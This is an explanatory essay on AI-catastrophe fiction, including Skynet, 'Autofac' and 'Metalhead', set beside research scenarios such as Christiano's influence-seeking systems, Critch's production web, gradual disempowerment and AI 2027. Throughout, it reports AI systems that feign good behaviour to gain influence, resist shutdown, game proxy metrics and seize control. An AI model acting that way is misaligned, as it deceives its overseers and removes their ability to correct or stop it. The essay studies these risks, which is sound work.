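# Science fiction about AI catastrophe and how people judge the danger of AI

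## What the films and television episodes show

Science fiction about AI catastrophe consists of novels, films and television episodes in which an artificial intelligence, a machine that does work otherwise requiring a human mind, causes or nearly causes a disaster. The genre is older than the computer. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers revolt and leave one man alive. Hollywood took up the theme in earnest later in the century, and many people got their first idea of how AI could go wrong from a film. The influence of these films has become contentious now that companies sell real AI systems and governments argue about how to control them. Some researchers and commentators think the films mislead people about the danger, others think they give a useful warning, and others think they make very little difference.

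The debate is about risk perception, which is how likely and how bad a person thinks a danger is, as distinct from how likely and how bad it actually is. The gravest danger in dispute is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. The terms overlap, but a misaligned system may do exactly what its makers told it to do, because their instructions were wrong from the start or have since become wrong.

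### Skynet and the autofac

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) is mostly a chase. A cyborg assassin arrives from 2029 to kill Sarah Connor, whose son will lead the human resistance against the machines, and the resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her. The AI catastrophe lies in the film's future, and viewers learn about it from a few of Reese's lines. The American military had put a new computer system, Skynet, in charge of its defences. Skynet "got smart", came to see all people as a threat, not just the enemy's, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them.

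*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) fills in the order of events. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic decisions from people. It learns fast and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet responds by launching a nuclear strike on Russia because it expects Russia to retaliate against the United States, and the exchange kills most of humanity. The war comes twenty-five days after Skynet goes online, and most of the decisive events happen in one night. Skynet is a rogue AI by any definition, and the war is one of the plainest depictions of existential risk in cinema.

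In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac", a long short story published in *Galaxy Science Fiction* in November 1955, people set up a network of armoured automatic factories, called autofacs, during a world war. The factories' control systems decide what food and consumer goods the population should get, and the factories make and deliver them. Five years later, people no longer have any way to give the factories instructions, and the trucks are still delivering goods.

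Three men from a settlement wait for a truck and wreck its load. The truck radios the factory and sets down an identical load, then stops the men when they try to put the goods back on board. They then complain, pretending to be disgusted by the milk. They receive a checklist of possible faults and write in the blank space that the product is "thoroughly pizzled", a meaningless phrase. In response, a humanoid data collector visits them. It can hold a conversation but doesn't understand concepts, so the men can't explain to it that they want the network to shut down before it uses up every resource.

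*The customer's always right*, a review in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, describes the men's next plan. They find out what their factory is running short of and leave a small chunk of it on the border between two factories' zones. The autofacs go to war over it. When the fighting seems to be over, the men search the ruins of a destroyed factory for machinery to salvage and find a hidden level that is still working. It is firing out metal seeds, each set up to build a miniature autofac. In the review's interpretation, some of the seeds are headed for the stars to gather resources for a dead race.

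An autofac is misaligned, though it never hates anybody. It pursues deliveries, which once stood in for meeting people's needs (researchers call such a stand-in a proxy objective), and it continues even when the deliveries no longer meet those needs. Whether it is also a rogue AI is harder to settle, because the people responsible for it are gone and they armoured it specifically to stop outsiders from interfering. The settlers are only its customers, who may return the milk it delivers but have no authority to shut it down.

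*Autofac (short story, streaming episode)*, a review from Robotics Through Science Fiction, calls the premise incoherent because Dick's factories are too stupid to notice that supply exceeds demand, yet clever enough to adapt their whole manufacturing process against attack. This objection is weaker than it seems. A factory that noticed nobody wanted its milk would change its behaviour only if it aimed to give people what they want, and it could be brilliant at protecting production without having that aim. The review compares Dick's factories with a real plant that General Motors opened at Saginaw in 1982 and ran mainly with robots. The plant won awards and ran very well, but it made parts for cars that too few people were buying. GM was able to close it in 1992, whereas Dick's settlers cannot shut their factories down.

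Travis Beacham adapted the story for *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams*, an anthology series that ran on Channel 4 and Amazon in 2017 and 2018. His version takes place twenty years after the war. The factory has stripped and polluted the land around it, and it delivers goods by drone, including clothes, electronics and Christmas decorations, according to Den of Geek's *Philip K. Dick’s Electric Dreams episode 8 review*. Charles Mudede, writing in the Seattle paper The Stranger, noted that people in this world struggle to find clean water but can easily get sneakers. He also noted that Amazon was selling the episode. Den of Geek's reviewer found the irony of Amazon paying for it the most satisfying thing about the episode.

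The plot starts out close to Dick's. Emily Zabriskie, the settlement's engineer, shoots down a drone, hacks into the old customer help desk and reports a pair of trainers as "pizzled". The factory sends Alice, an android that looks like a beautiful woman. Janelle Monáe plays her with mechanical blinks and an unwavering voice. Emily forces Alice to help, and the group gets into the factory with the means to blow it up. The story then departs from Dick's. The war had left the autofac with no consumers for its goods, so it manufactured consumers. The settlers are androids with perceptual filters that keep them from finding out. Emily, who was modeled on the autofac's inventor, has already worked this out. She carries code that destroys the factory from within, and her people live on without it.

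Beacham's twist arguably illustrates misalignment better than anything in the original. A machine whose job is to supply goods to consumers has no consumers left, and it solves the problem as literally as it can. But reviewers mostly took the episode to be about something else. The Tech's critic saw a message about agency like that of *Ex Machina*, the 2014 film about an android who escapes her maker, and Den of Geek's critic focused on whether Emily's people count as real.

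### The episode that people take for Black Mirror

"Autofac", the episode about an AI company that goes on delivering worthless packages, belongs to *Electric Dreams*, not *Black Mirror*. Charlie Brooker's *Black Mirror* ran to 33 episodes and one interactive film between December 2011 and April 2025, and none of them is about an automated company that sends out goods nobody wants. The two series are easy to confuse because both are anthologies of stand-alone stories about technology, and critics often compared them, as The Stranger noted at the time. Channel 4 was also involved in both, and broadcast the first two series of *Black Mirror* before Netflix outbid it. Searching for "Autofac" by title is safer than searching by episode number, since Den of Geek reviewed it as the eighth episode and The Tech, which watched it on Amazon, as the second.

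The *Black Mirror* episode closest to an AI catastrophe story is "Metalhead", which David Slade directed from Brooker's script and Netflix released on 29 December 2017. It is 41 minutes long and in black and white. Three people drive through a dead landscape to a warehouse to find something that will ease the pain of a dying person called Jack. A four-legged robot, a "dog", is sitting behind the box they want. It sprays two of them with shrapnel that contains trackers and kills both men within minutes. The third, Bella, spends the rest of the episode running from it. She cuts a tracker out of her leg, sits up a tree and throws sweets at the dog until its battery runs down, then blinds it with paint and shoots it. Before it stops working, it sprays her with more trackers, and one lodges in her jugular vein. More dogs are on their way as she puts a knife to her own throat.

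The camera then returns to the warehouse and shows that the box held dozens of teddy bears. With its warehouse, its package and a machine standing over it, "Metalhead" made Bryan Bishop of The Verge wonder whether Brooker had Amazon and its delivery drones in mind. But the people in "Metalhead" want the goods badly enough to die for them, whereas the people in "Autofac" can't stop the goods from coming.

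"Metalhead" also tells its audience almost nothing about the cause of the disaster. An essay on the series in The Intercept remarked that viewers never learn who controls the robot, if anyone does. In Brooker's first script, a man operated the dog from his home, and in one scene he left the controls to give his children a bath. Brooker cut him as superfluous. Slade has since explained that he and Brooker thought of the dogs as weapons from a war, which would mean the dog had been left switched on and was not rogue or misaligned. The episode doesn't reveal this, and critics called it a stripped-down *Terminator*.

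Two other *Black Mirror* episodes come close to AI catastrophe, but people do most of the damage in both. In "Hated in the Nation" (2016), a former employee of a firm that makes robotic bees uses them to kill some 400,000 people. In "Plaything" (2025), creatures from a computer game take over Britain's emergency broadcasts to reprogram human brains, helped by a man who has cared for them for decades.

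### How typical the stories are

Journalists who write about film tend to treat hostile AI like Skynet as the norm. RTÉ's *Why do so many films show AI going rogue*, prompted by the Netflix film *Atlas*, calls the machine that breaks through its programming the most familiar trope, and DW's *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025) makes a similar claim in its title. These are impressions, which may rest on whichever films the writer happens to remember. Content analysis is a more careful method, in which a researcher picks works by a stated rule, records the same features for each one, and counts how often they appear.

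Even counting how often AI appears in films is difficult. *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, an analysis by the data newsletter Stat Significant, used a trained model to identify films with an AI character from more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries. The share rose in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, reaching nearly 15 per cent of mainstream films in the present decade. That seems high, but it depends on what the model classified as an AI, and models classify some works oddly. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a project that uses science fiction to improve robots' behaviour, contains a list of works in which a robot or AI behaves well or badly. The list, which a language model compiled from memory, includes Georges Méliès's *A Trip to the Moon* (1902), which has moon-dwellers but no robots.

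Human researchers also have to decide what to include, and that choice can affect the results more than the counting does. The study behind SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) sorted Western AI films from the 1970s to the 2010s into three kinds of narrative: threat, liberation and relationships. Its narrow definition of AI excluded films with cyborgs, a rule that, read strictly, leaves out *The Terminator*.

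Saffari and colleagues (2021), as reported in *Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), a paper that criticises inflated claims about machine intelligence, examined the 134 science-fiction films rated highest on the film database IMDb. Of the 108 AI robots they studied, 74 (about 69 per cent) were humanoid, and 68 of those 74 could interact with people at a near-human level. Saffari's team also described a common plot in which people look down on machines that are self-aware and want to survive, conflict follows, and humanity faces a stronger and cleverer opponent. This is recognisably Skynet's story, but *Position* gives no figure for how many of the films follow it. Because the study looked at robots, understood as things that sense and act, it was also bound to find many machines with bodies.

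Written fiction differs from film and television. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) covers 115 fictional AIs chosen by seven experts from the Japanese association of science-fiction writers. Of these AIs, 93 first appeared in novels and only seven in films. Two experts scored the AIs on features such as consciousness, language, learning, connection to a network and friendliness towards people, and their scores agreed well (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A clustering method then sorted the AIs into four groups by their scores.

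The largest group, 46 of the 115 (40 per cent), consists of human-like characters such as Astro Boy and the robots of Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. Their most common job is housework. Another 26 are "buddies", helpers in the form of a vehicle or a piece of equipment, including HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A further 25 are "infrastructure" AIs such as Skynet, networked systems that mostly run facilities. All of these date from 1970 or later, which suggests that writers needed real computer networks before they could imagine one taking over. The remaining 18 are "machines", narrow devices that mostly don't learn and that often harm society by being inflexible. Dick's factory would fit this group in its obstinacy, but not in its ability to talk and adapt to attack.

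The AIs score higher for friendliness than stories about killer robots might suggest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average is about 0.73 for the whole sample, 0.84 for the human-like AIs and 0.82 for the infrastructure group, which includes Skynet. Buddies and machines average lower, at 0.56 and 0.58, although the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. By this measure, the typical science fiction AI is fairly friendly towards people, and Skynet is unusual for its group.

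Osawa and colleagues asked their experts for variety, so their figures don't show that the journalists miscounted. Where several AIs resembled one another, the rule was to keep the original and drop the copies, so a hundred imitations of Skynet would not have changed the figures. Nearly all the works are Japanese or American, with slightly more from Japan. The sample is a good guide to the range of AIs that writers have imagined, but not to what someone who goes to the cinema twice a year has seen. The top-rated films are better evidence of that, and their AIs tend to be humanoid and hostile.

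Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, produced the most widely used classification of the themes. They sorted what people imagine about AI into four pairs of hopes and fears. In their scheme, a hope turns into a fear through loss of control. The hope of a much longer life goes with the fear of losing one's identity in getting it. The hope of a life without work goes with the fear of becoming redundant. The hope that machines will gratify people's desires goes with the fear that people will then have no use for one another. The hope that AI will give its owners power over others goes with the fear of an uprising.

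*The Terminator* depicts an AI uprising. "Autofac" starts from the hope of a life without work. Cave and Dihal pair that hope with the fear of becoming redundant, which doesn't quite match the story, since Dick's settlers would love to be redundant to the factory but are stuck being its customers. Cave and Dihal based their scheme on 300 works, including non-fiction, and three of its four fears need no violence, so there is plenty of material for other kinds of AI story. *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (2026), the newest study, offers suggestive evidence of how much of that material reaches a mass audience, but it covers only nine feature films, each with at least 200,000 votes on IMDb. The live-action dystopias among them are associated with a pessimistic view of technology, while a number of hybrid films shift from threat towards coexistence, especially when the plot has an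 AI caring for people or managing things for them. Nine films can illustrate this shift but are too few to establish how common it is.

### Why drama wants a villain with a body

"Autofac" exists as both a short story and a television episode, so comparing the two comes close to testing how the screen changes an idea. Most of the robots in Dick's story are shaped for their jobs rather than like humans, and Robotics Through Science Fiction counts the descriptions of them among the story's charms. Beacham's episode centres on an android played by a well-known performer and gives the heroine a boyfriend who begs her not to go. The same review dismisses the episode as a mishmash of humanoid robots and interpersonal conflict. The story ends with the factories spreading, while the episode ends with one clever woman beating the machine. Tastes changed in the sixty years between the two, so the medium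 does not explain every difference, but all of these changes shift attention towards individual characters.

The reasons are practical. An actor needs someone to act against, and a logistics network can't fill that role. The *Terminator* series had this problem from the start because Skynet is a computer system that the early films hardly show. Cameron's solution was to have it send a humanlike machine, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger. Later directors gave Skynet itself a face, Helena Bonham Carter's on a monitor in *Terminator Salvation* (2009) and Matt Smith's in *Terminator Genisys* (2015). Osawa and colleagues add another reason. In their data, AIs made up of many units, as real computer systems often are, came out as less human. They suggest that people find it hard to picture one intelligence made up of many simpler ones.

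Giving machines a motive has a longer history. From early on, stories about artificial people were about servants, and Osawa and colleagues read the human-like robots since *R.U.R.* as standing for slave labour and for fear between groups of people. Audiences immediately understand why a slave would revolt. They understand the wish to survive even faster, and it drives the common plot in Saffari's films, in which people try to switch the machine off and it fights back. An autofac has no comparable motive. It acts as it does because people wrote a specification in wartime that outlived its purpose, which is interesting to think about but very hard to film.

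A plot also needs an ending. Soil and water that degrade over twenty years offer no obvious last scene, and a failure that builds up through many ordinary decisions has no headquarters. Beacham gave his story a headquarters and sent his heroine in to destroy it.

"Metalhead" is an exception because its robot dogs have no motive. Slade said that they are intelligent enough to solve problems but have no feelings. The episode still works as horror, which suggests that the dog's body and the chase matter more to the horror than a villain's reasons do. To remove the motive, Brooker cut the operator at home, the one character who could have told viewers who was responsible. The cut was a sound decision for the script, but it left viewers unable to tell whether the dog was rogue, misaligned or obedient.

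All of this is about what makes a scene work and has no bearing on which disasters are likely. People easily confuse the two, a mistake the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls good-story bias.

### Stories without an uprising

Like Dick, Kurt Vonnegut worried in the 1950s about machines that produce too much. In his novel *Player Piano* (1952), automation feeds and houses everyone but leaves most people with no useful work outside the army and a public works corps. They rise up, and the rebels in one city smash the machines. Before the authorities have retaken the city, a crowd gathers around a man who is happily repairing a vending machine for Orange-O, a soft drink that almost no one in the country likes. The machines have no plans of their own, and it is people who build them, suffer from them, destroy them and then start to rebuild them.

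Frederik Pohl came even closer to "Autofac" in "The Waging of the Peace", a satirical story in which the US government has banned advertising and is laying siege to its own factories. The factories are automatic, deep underground and nearly impossible to damage, and they keep sending out heavily defended trucks of consumer goods. They learn from every attack how to resist the next one. A car dealer named Bill Cossett and his colleagues finally get inside by disguising themselves as raw materials, and they cut off the supply. During the picnic to celebrate, another truck comes out. The factory has learned to make its products from pure force fields, without any materials, and nobody will ever be able to get rid of last year's models. Pohl treats the idea as comedy and Dick treats it with dread, but the machines in both stories do not wish anyone harm.

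The best-known screen story of this type is Pixar's children's film *WALL-E* (2008). It begins on an Earth left empty because its people, customers of a single giant corporation, have buried it in rubbish. One small robot is still compacting the heaps after seven hundred years. The humans live on a cruise ship in space, where machines do everything for them and they have grown too soft to walk. All this harm came about slowly and with people's consent, but the film also has a villain, the ship's autopilot, which fights the captain to stop him from going home. Unusually for a villain, it is following a secret order never to return to Earth, which an executive gave centuries ago and no one alive has the authority to withdraw. In this it resembles the automated factory in Philip K. Dick's "Autofac". The director, Andrew Stanton, still gave the autopilot a glowing red eye and had the captain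 get to his feet and switch it off by hand.

In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), Theodore, a lonely man who writes letters for other people, falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system, who has a voice but no body. She is kind to him throughout, and nobody tries to shut her down. He is hurt when he asks whether she is talking to anyone else, and she tells him that she is talking to 8,316 others at that moment and is in love with 641 of them. Later all the operating systems leave for somewhere she can't describe to him. The film ends with Theodore on a roof next to a neighbour whose operating system has left her too. In Cave and Dihal's scheme, the film shows both the hope for gratification and the fear paired with it, because Theodore gets the perfect companion and stops needing other people.

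## The failures researchers describe, with and without violence

Researchers have described in detail how AI could ruin a society without attacking anyone, and the automated factories in "Autofac" resemble those accounts much more than Skynet does. But several of the same researchers also expect violence, some at the end of a long decline and some with hardly any warning. Commentators often contrast violent films with experts who worry about slower, duller dangers, and they are about half right.

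A diffuse failure is harm that builds up through many ordinary decisions and systems, with no attack and no single moment of disaster. In an abrupt takeover, AI systems seize control quickly and despite resistance. Most of the accounts below contain elements of both.

### Scoring a factory on deliveries

Diffuse failures usually involve a proxy objective that is easy to measure, such as the autofac's deliveries. Suppose a town needs 100 packages a month, each worth 1 point to it. Every package after the hundredth subtracts 0.2 points, because someone has to store it or get rid of it. The factory's owners can't measure what a package is worth to anyone, so they score the factory on the number it delivers. If it delivers *n* packages, and *n* is at least 100, the town gains 100 − 0.2 × (*n* − 100) points.

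| Packages delivered in a month | Factory's score | Town's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | −80 |

For the first hundred packages, the score and the town's gain are the same number, so an inspector who tested the scoring rule in that range would think it was perfect. After that, the score keeps rising while the town's gain falls. At 600 packages, the nuisance cancels out the whole benefit. At 1,000, the town is worse off than if the factory had never opened, although the score is ten times what it was when the town was doing best. The factory hasn't malfunctioned or disobeyed anyone, and making it more efficient would only make things worse.

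A real town would complain long before that. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post that AI safety researchers still cite, explains why complaining might not help for long. Christiano opens by saying that failure probably won't look like the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. He then tells a story in two parts.

In the first part, Christiano argues that goals that are easy to measure are already easier to achieve, and that machine learning widens the gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies for whatever works. A campaign can use trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help him figure out whether he *should*, because no quick measurement shows whether it has succeeded. Christiano gives several more pairs, such as reducing reported crimes and actually preventing crime, or increasing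 someone's wealth on paper and increasing their control over resources.

Eventually the strategy that scores best is one nobody wanted. A police force judged by the number of complaints can lower it by preventing crime or by suppressing complaints. Investors who want their profits to do some good end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking that they have. For a while people notice such problems and improve the targets. The owners of the invented factory, for example, could take off a point for every complaint. The factory could then deliver fewer packages or make complaints harder to file, and trial and error would find whichever scored better. As the systems grow more complex, Christiano expects that people will no longer be able to design the corrections themselves and will hand that job to automated processes with measurable targets of their own.

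In the failure Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people eventually lose the ability to influence where their society is going, but nobody has to die. He doubts that there would be a single point at which everybody agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and educated people would disagree about whether the situation was good or bad. A state that slowed down would fall behind the others economically and militarily.

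### Systems that seek influence

The second part of his story ends very differently. To train an AI system, developers in effect search through a vast number of possible ways of behaving and keep the ones that score well. Some of the resulting systems might try to gain influence. Such a system would score well in training because doing what the trainers reward is a good way to get more influence later, so developers can't use the score to distinguish it from a system that simply does its job.

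Christiano says he doesn't know how often developers would come across such systems. He worries because influence is useful for many different goals, while the developers' intended goal is a narrow target. He is somewhat reassured that training changes a system gradually, so the system may be aiming at roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to fake good behaviour. But once a system understands its situation, making it seek influence slightly more would improve its score about as much as making it slightly better at understanding what people want. Testing for good behaviour then rewards the systems that are best at appearing well behaved.

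At first these systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might steal money and disappear, or an automated police system might start seizing resources to prevent its own shutdown. If people handle small failures well, they may never face a medium-sized one that frightens them into addressing the larger problem. Eventually society depends so much on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Systems that behaved well only to gain influence then no longer have a reason to behave well. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few of them to start misbehaving, which puts more strain on the rest, and the failures spread. Christiano expects "lots of obvious destruction", though he also describes a bloodless version in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens.

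The best-known description of a non-violent AI catastrophe has a violent second half. Christiano writes that the two kinds of failure can blend into each other, with no clear line between a system whose proxy has broken down completely and one that was never really pursuing the proxy.

### The production web and "Autofac"

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, was more interested in the pressure that companies put on one another. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines technology firms selling software that can manage staff and recommend business decisions. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it, and some replace even their chief executives. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other. Within a few years this "production web"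 can run without outside input, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

Each company roughly aims to maximise production in its own sector, but it actually pursues goals its software learned from practices that worked early on, and nobody can identify those goals from the software's parameters. People get plenty of cheap goods. Regulators lose track of how the companies produce them, and lawyers can't make a case against the companies because the test in competition law is whether consumers are better off, and they plainly are. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and the facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies then use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people die out without any machine attacking them.

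Critch then rearranges the steps of the story to show that it still ends the same way. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom until the stricter ones loosen theirs. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Talking the whole group out of going may even be easier than talking one person out of it. Similarly, Critch argues, fixing or shutting down one AI system or one company would not reduce the competitive pressure.

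One commenter on the post raised a good objection by asking when a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would start using its resources against them. Such a company would also automate everything, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could, but its shareholders presumably want to stay alive. The objection suggests that Critch's stories need misalignment inside the individual companies as well as competition between them. On that reading, the companies are deadly because of what their software happened to learn, and nobody stops them because of competition.

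He also describes faster versions. In one, automated organisations spend their first year making everybody happy, and by the end of it robots are building 100,000 free houses a day. In the second year, three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories in about six hours each, and they divide the planet into sectors to avoid a war. Critch notes that "Autofac" "bears a strong resemblance" to this. In another story, two countries each set up a system to detect attacks and retaliate with everything they have, and a malfunction in one system kills everyone. This is roughly the war in *Terminator 2* without a self-aware machine. Putting people in charge of the final decision doesn't help if the system gives them false information.

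Critch's production web resembles the factories in Dick's "Autofac", which run without human input, defend themselves, use up resources that people need and reproduce. But a government at war set up Dick's network, whereas Critch's web grows in peacetime because each company has a sensible business reason to take the next step. Dick's factories were armoured from the start, while the companies in the production web build up their defences as they grow. The settlers in "Autofac" also know from the first page that something has gone wrong. Christiano and Critch both expect people to like what they are getting for years. So even a story with no villain makes this kind of failure much easier to notice than the researchers think it would be.

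### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most systematic account of a diffuse failure. It starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well mainly because they need people to function. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting or going on strike. But much of their influence comes from the institutions' need for human work and thought, without anyone intending it. This influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

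They illustrate this with a cup of coffee. Farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply it for the money, and the customer can pay because somebody needs her work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP, and workers have received around 60 per cent for over a century. If AI could do nearly all of this work more cheaply, workers would no longer receive most of the money, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

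Each company would have good reasons to replace workers with AI, starting with the fact that its rivals would be doing so. It can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a person takes years to learn the job. Payroll taxes and minimum wages add to the cost of human labour, and the law puts few comparable costs on AI. Expecting automation also speeds it up, because people don't train for jobs they think will disappear, which leaves employers more dependent on machines.

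Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a worse outcome. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy does. Standard economic statistics would look excellent. In the worse one, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. This could end in human extinction without anyone deciding to kill people.

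The argument about culture is similar. Ideologies that ruined their believers have tended to die out with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful ideologies could get. If AI systems wrote, spread and selected ideas among themselves, that limit would no longer hold. The paper's early example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models would then slip into the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the harm was small. The example shows text about AI influencing later models, but it is far from showing that machines could run a culture without people.

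A state needs its citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which can give their citizens less attention because they need them less. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, and it would also have automated police that could predict a protest and stop it.

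Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one of these institutions to check another can just move the problem. For example, a government could rein in an economy that had stopped serving people by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Nobody would starve, but citizens would depend completely on a state that no longer depended on them.

The historical part of this argument has evidence behind it, but most of the rest depends on a forecast that AI will replace nearly all human work. The account is very different from *The Terminator* because every AI system in it could be doing exactly what its operator asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that getting individual systems to follow instructions won't be enough to prevent the outcome, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

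### Slow causes and a sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. "Decisive" risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a single AI system far more capable than people. "Accumulative" risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

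These terms don't correspond exactly to violent and non-violent. Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have polluted public debate, and AI-driven surveillance is everywhere. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. These problems build up slowly, and then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the markets, riots break out, people trust each other too little to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The causes are diffuse, but the scenario still includes an attack and a moment of disaster, which a film could show with few changes.

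*Gradual Disempowerment* cites Kasirzadeh as a predecessor, but in its account institutions can drift away from human interests while society keeps functioning. Classification schemes tend to combine the two ideas. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a single category for gradual loss of control, which it describes as unintentional and involving many AI systems. The category's definition comes from the idea of accumulating disruptions, and its example comes from the idea of disempowerment. In the example, widespread use of AI pushes people out of their jobs until they can't afford to live. Much of the remedy would then have to come late in the process, in how society manages AI and provides for people's needs.

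### Takeover without hatred

Some of the researchers most worried about AI expect a machine takeover much closer to the ones in films. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, treats rapid seizure of control by AI as the conventional account of existential catastrophe, citing eight works published between 2008 and 2026. The gradual scenarios are more recent.

The mechanism they describe rests on two claims, which Kasirzadeh sets out. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a silly one. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. A system will probably achieve more of its goal, whatever that is, if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligent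 AI has the job of making as many paperclips as possible. It gets rid of people because they might switch it off and their bodies contain usable material. In an older example, which a standard textbook credits to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an AI takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for proving a mathematical conjecture.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that companies can't choose exactly what an AI system will end up pursuing, because they grow it through training rather than design it piece by piece. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a system much more intelligent than people would pursue something its makers never intended, and that people would die as a side effect when it took the resources they need to live.

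*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives a dated timeline for a similar mechanism. An AI company uses its systems to speed up its own research, and each generation helps to build the next. One generation is misaligned and capable enough to shape its successor to suit its own goals. In the worse of the scenario's two endings, the US government fears losing a race with China and lets the systems take on more and more. The systems are helpful for a couple of years, but in 2030, when people have become an obstacle, they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. The takeover is abrupt, but it follows a long, peaceful period in which people hand over power for much the same reasons as in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

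Skynet resembles these failures more than its critics suppose. It attacks because its operators try to switch it off, which is what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. The films treat self-awareness as the turning point, but in the mechanism experts describe, a system can plan around an off switch without self-awareness, hatred or fear. The paperclip maximiser, for example, has no hostility toward people. Skynet also reveals itself within weeks and then has to fight a resistance for decades, whereas Christiano's influence-seekers behave well until nobody could recover from their misbehaviour, so a film about them would have no resistance in it.

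How quickly AI's abilities improve may determine which kind of catastrophe is more plausible. Christiano's story assumes that many people are already using capable AI when things go wrong. If progress were fast enough, he writes, his expectations would look more like the caricature he started with.

Researchers disagree about which of these failures is most likely. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of five scenarios. These included a single hostile system that quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, each half of Christiano's story, and a war between people that AI had made worse. The scenarios overlap, so the answers are only a rough guide. Earlier surveys had concentrated on how likely a catastrophe was. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*,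 on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that in one from 2012 to 2014, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the probability at around 20 per cent and technical researchers put it at around 7 per cent. People who thought the question was stupid may not have replied.

### Whether people would let it happen

Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised both kinds of account in a podcast interview, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). He objected to the abrupt takeover account partly because of its method. According to the classic argument, an advanced AI will probably be dangerous because most possible goals would make it dangerous. Garfinkel pointed out that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, yet nobody expects to board one like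 that. The danger depends on whether the process that produces the technology tends to pick out safe designs. Engineers already train systems to do subtle things that no one can specify exactly, such as recognising faces. Christiano's worry about training partly answers this objection, because if training rewards a system for seeming safe, it may pick out unsafe designs.

Garfinkel also argued that gradual change gives people time. They would see smaller failures before larger ones and could have institutions ready. He admitted that this doesn't guarantee success, since people have watched climate change coming for decades, but he thought it much better than waking up one day to a different climate. This is probably the best reason to be less afraid of diffuse failures than of abrupt ones. One reply, from Christiano, is that quick fixes for small failures may hide the larger problem. Another,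 from Critch's example of competing companies, is that competition can stop people from acting alone on a problem they see clearly.

Garfinkel also complained that the newer arguments came down to a couple of blog posts, which was fair in 2020. It is less fair now that *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's paper have set out the case at length, but they too consist of arguments and scenarios. *Gradual Disempowerment* does propose measures that could test its claims, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

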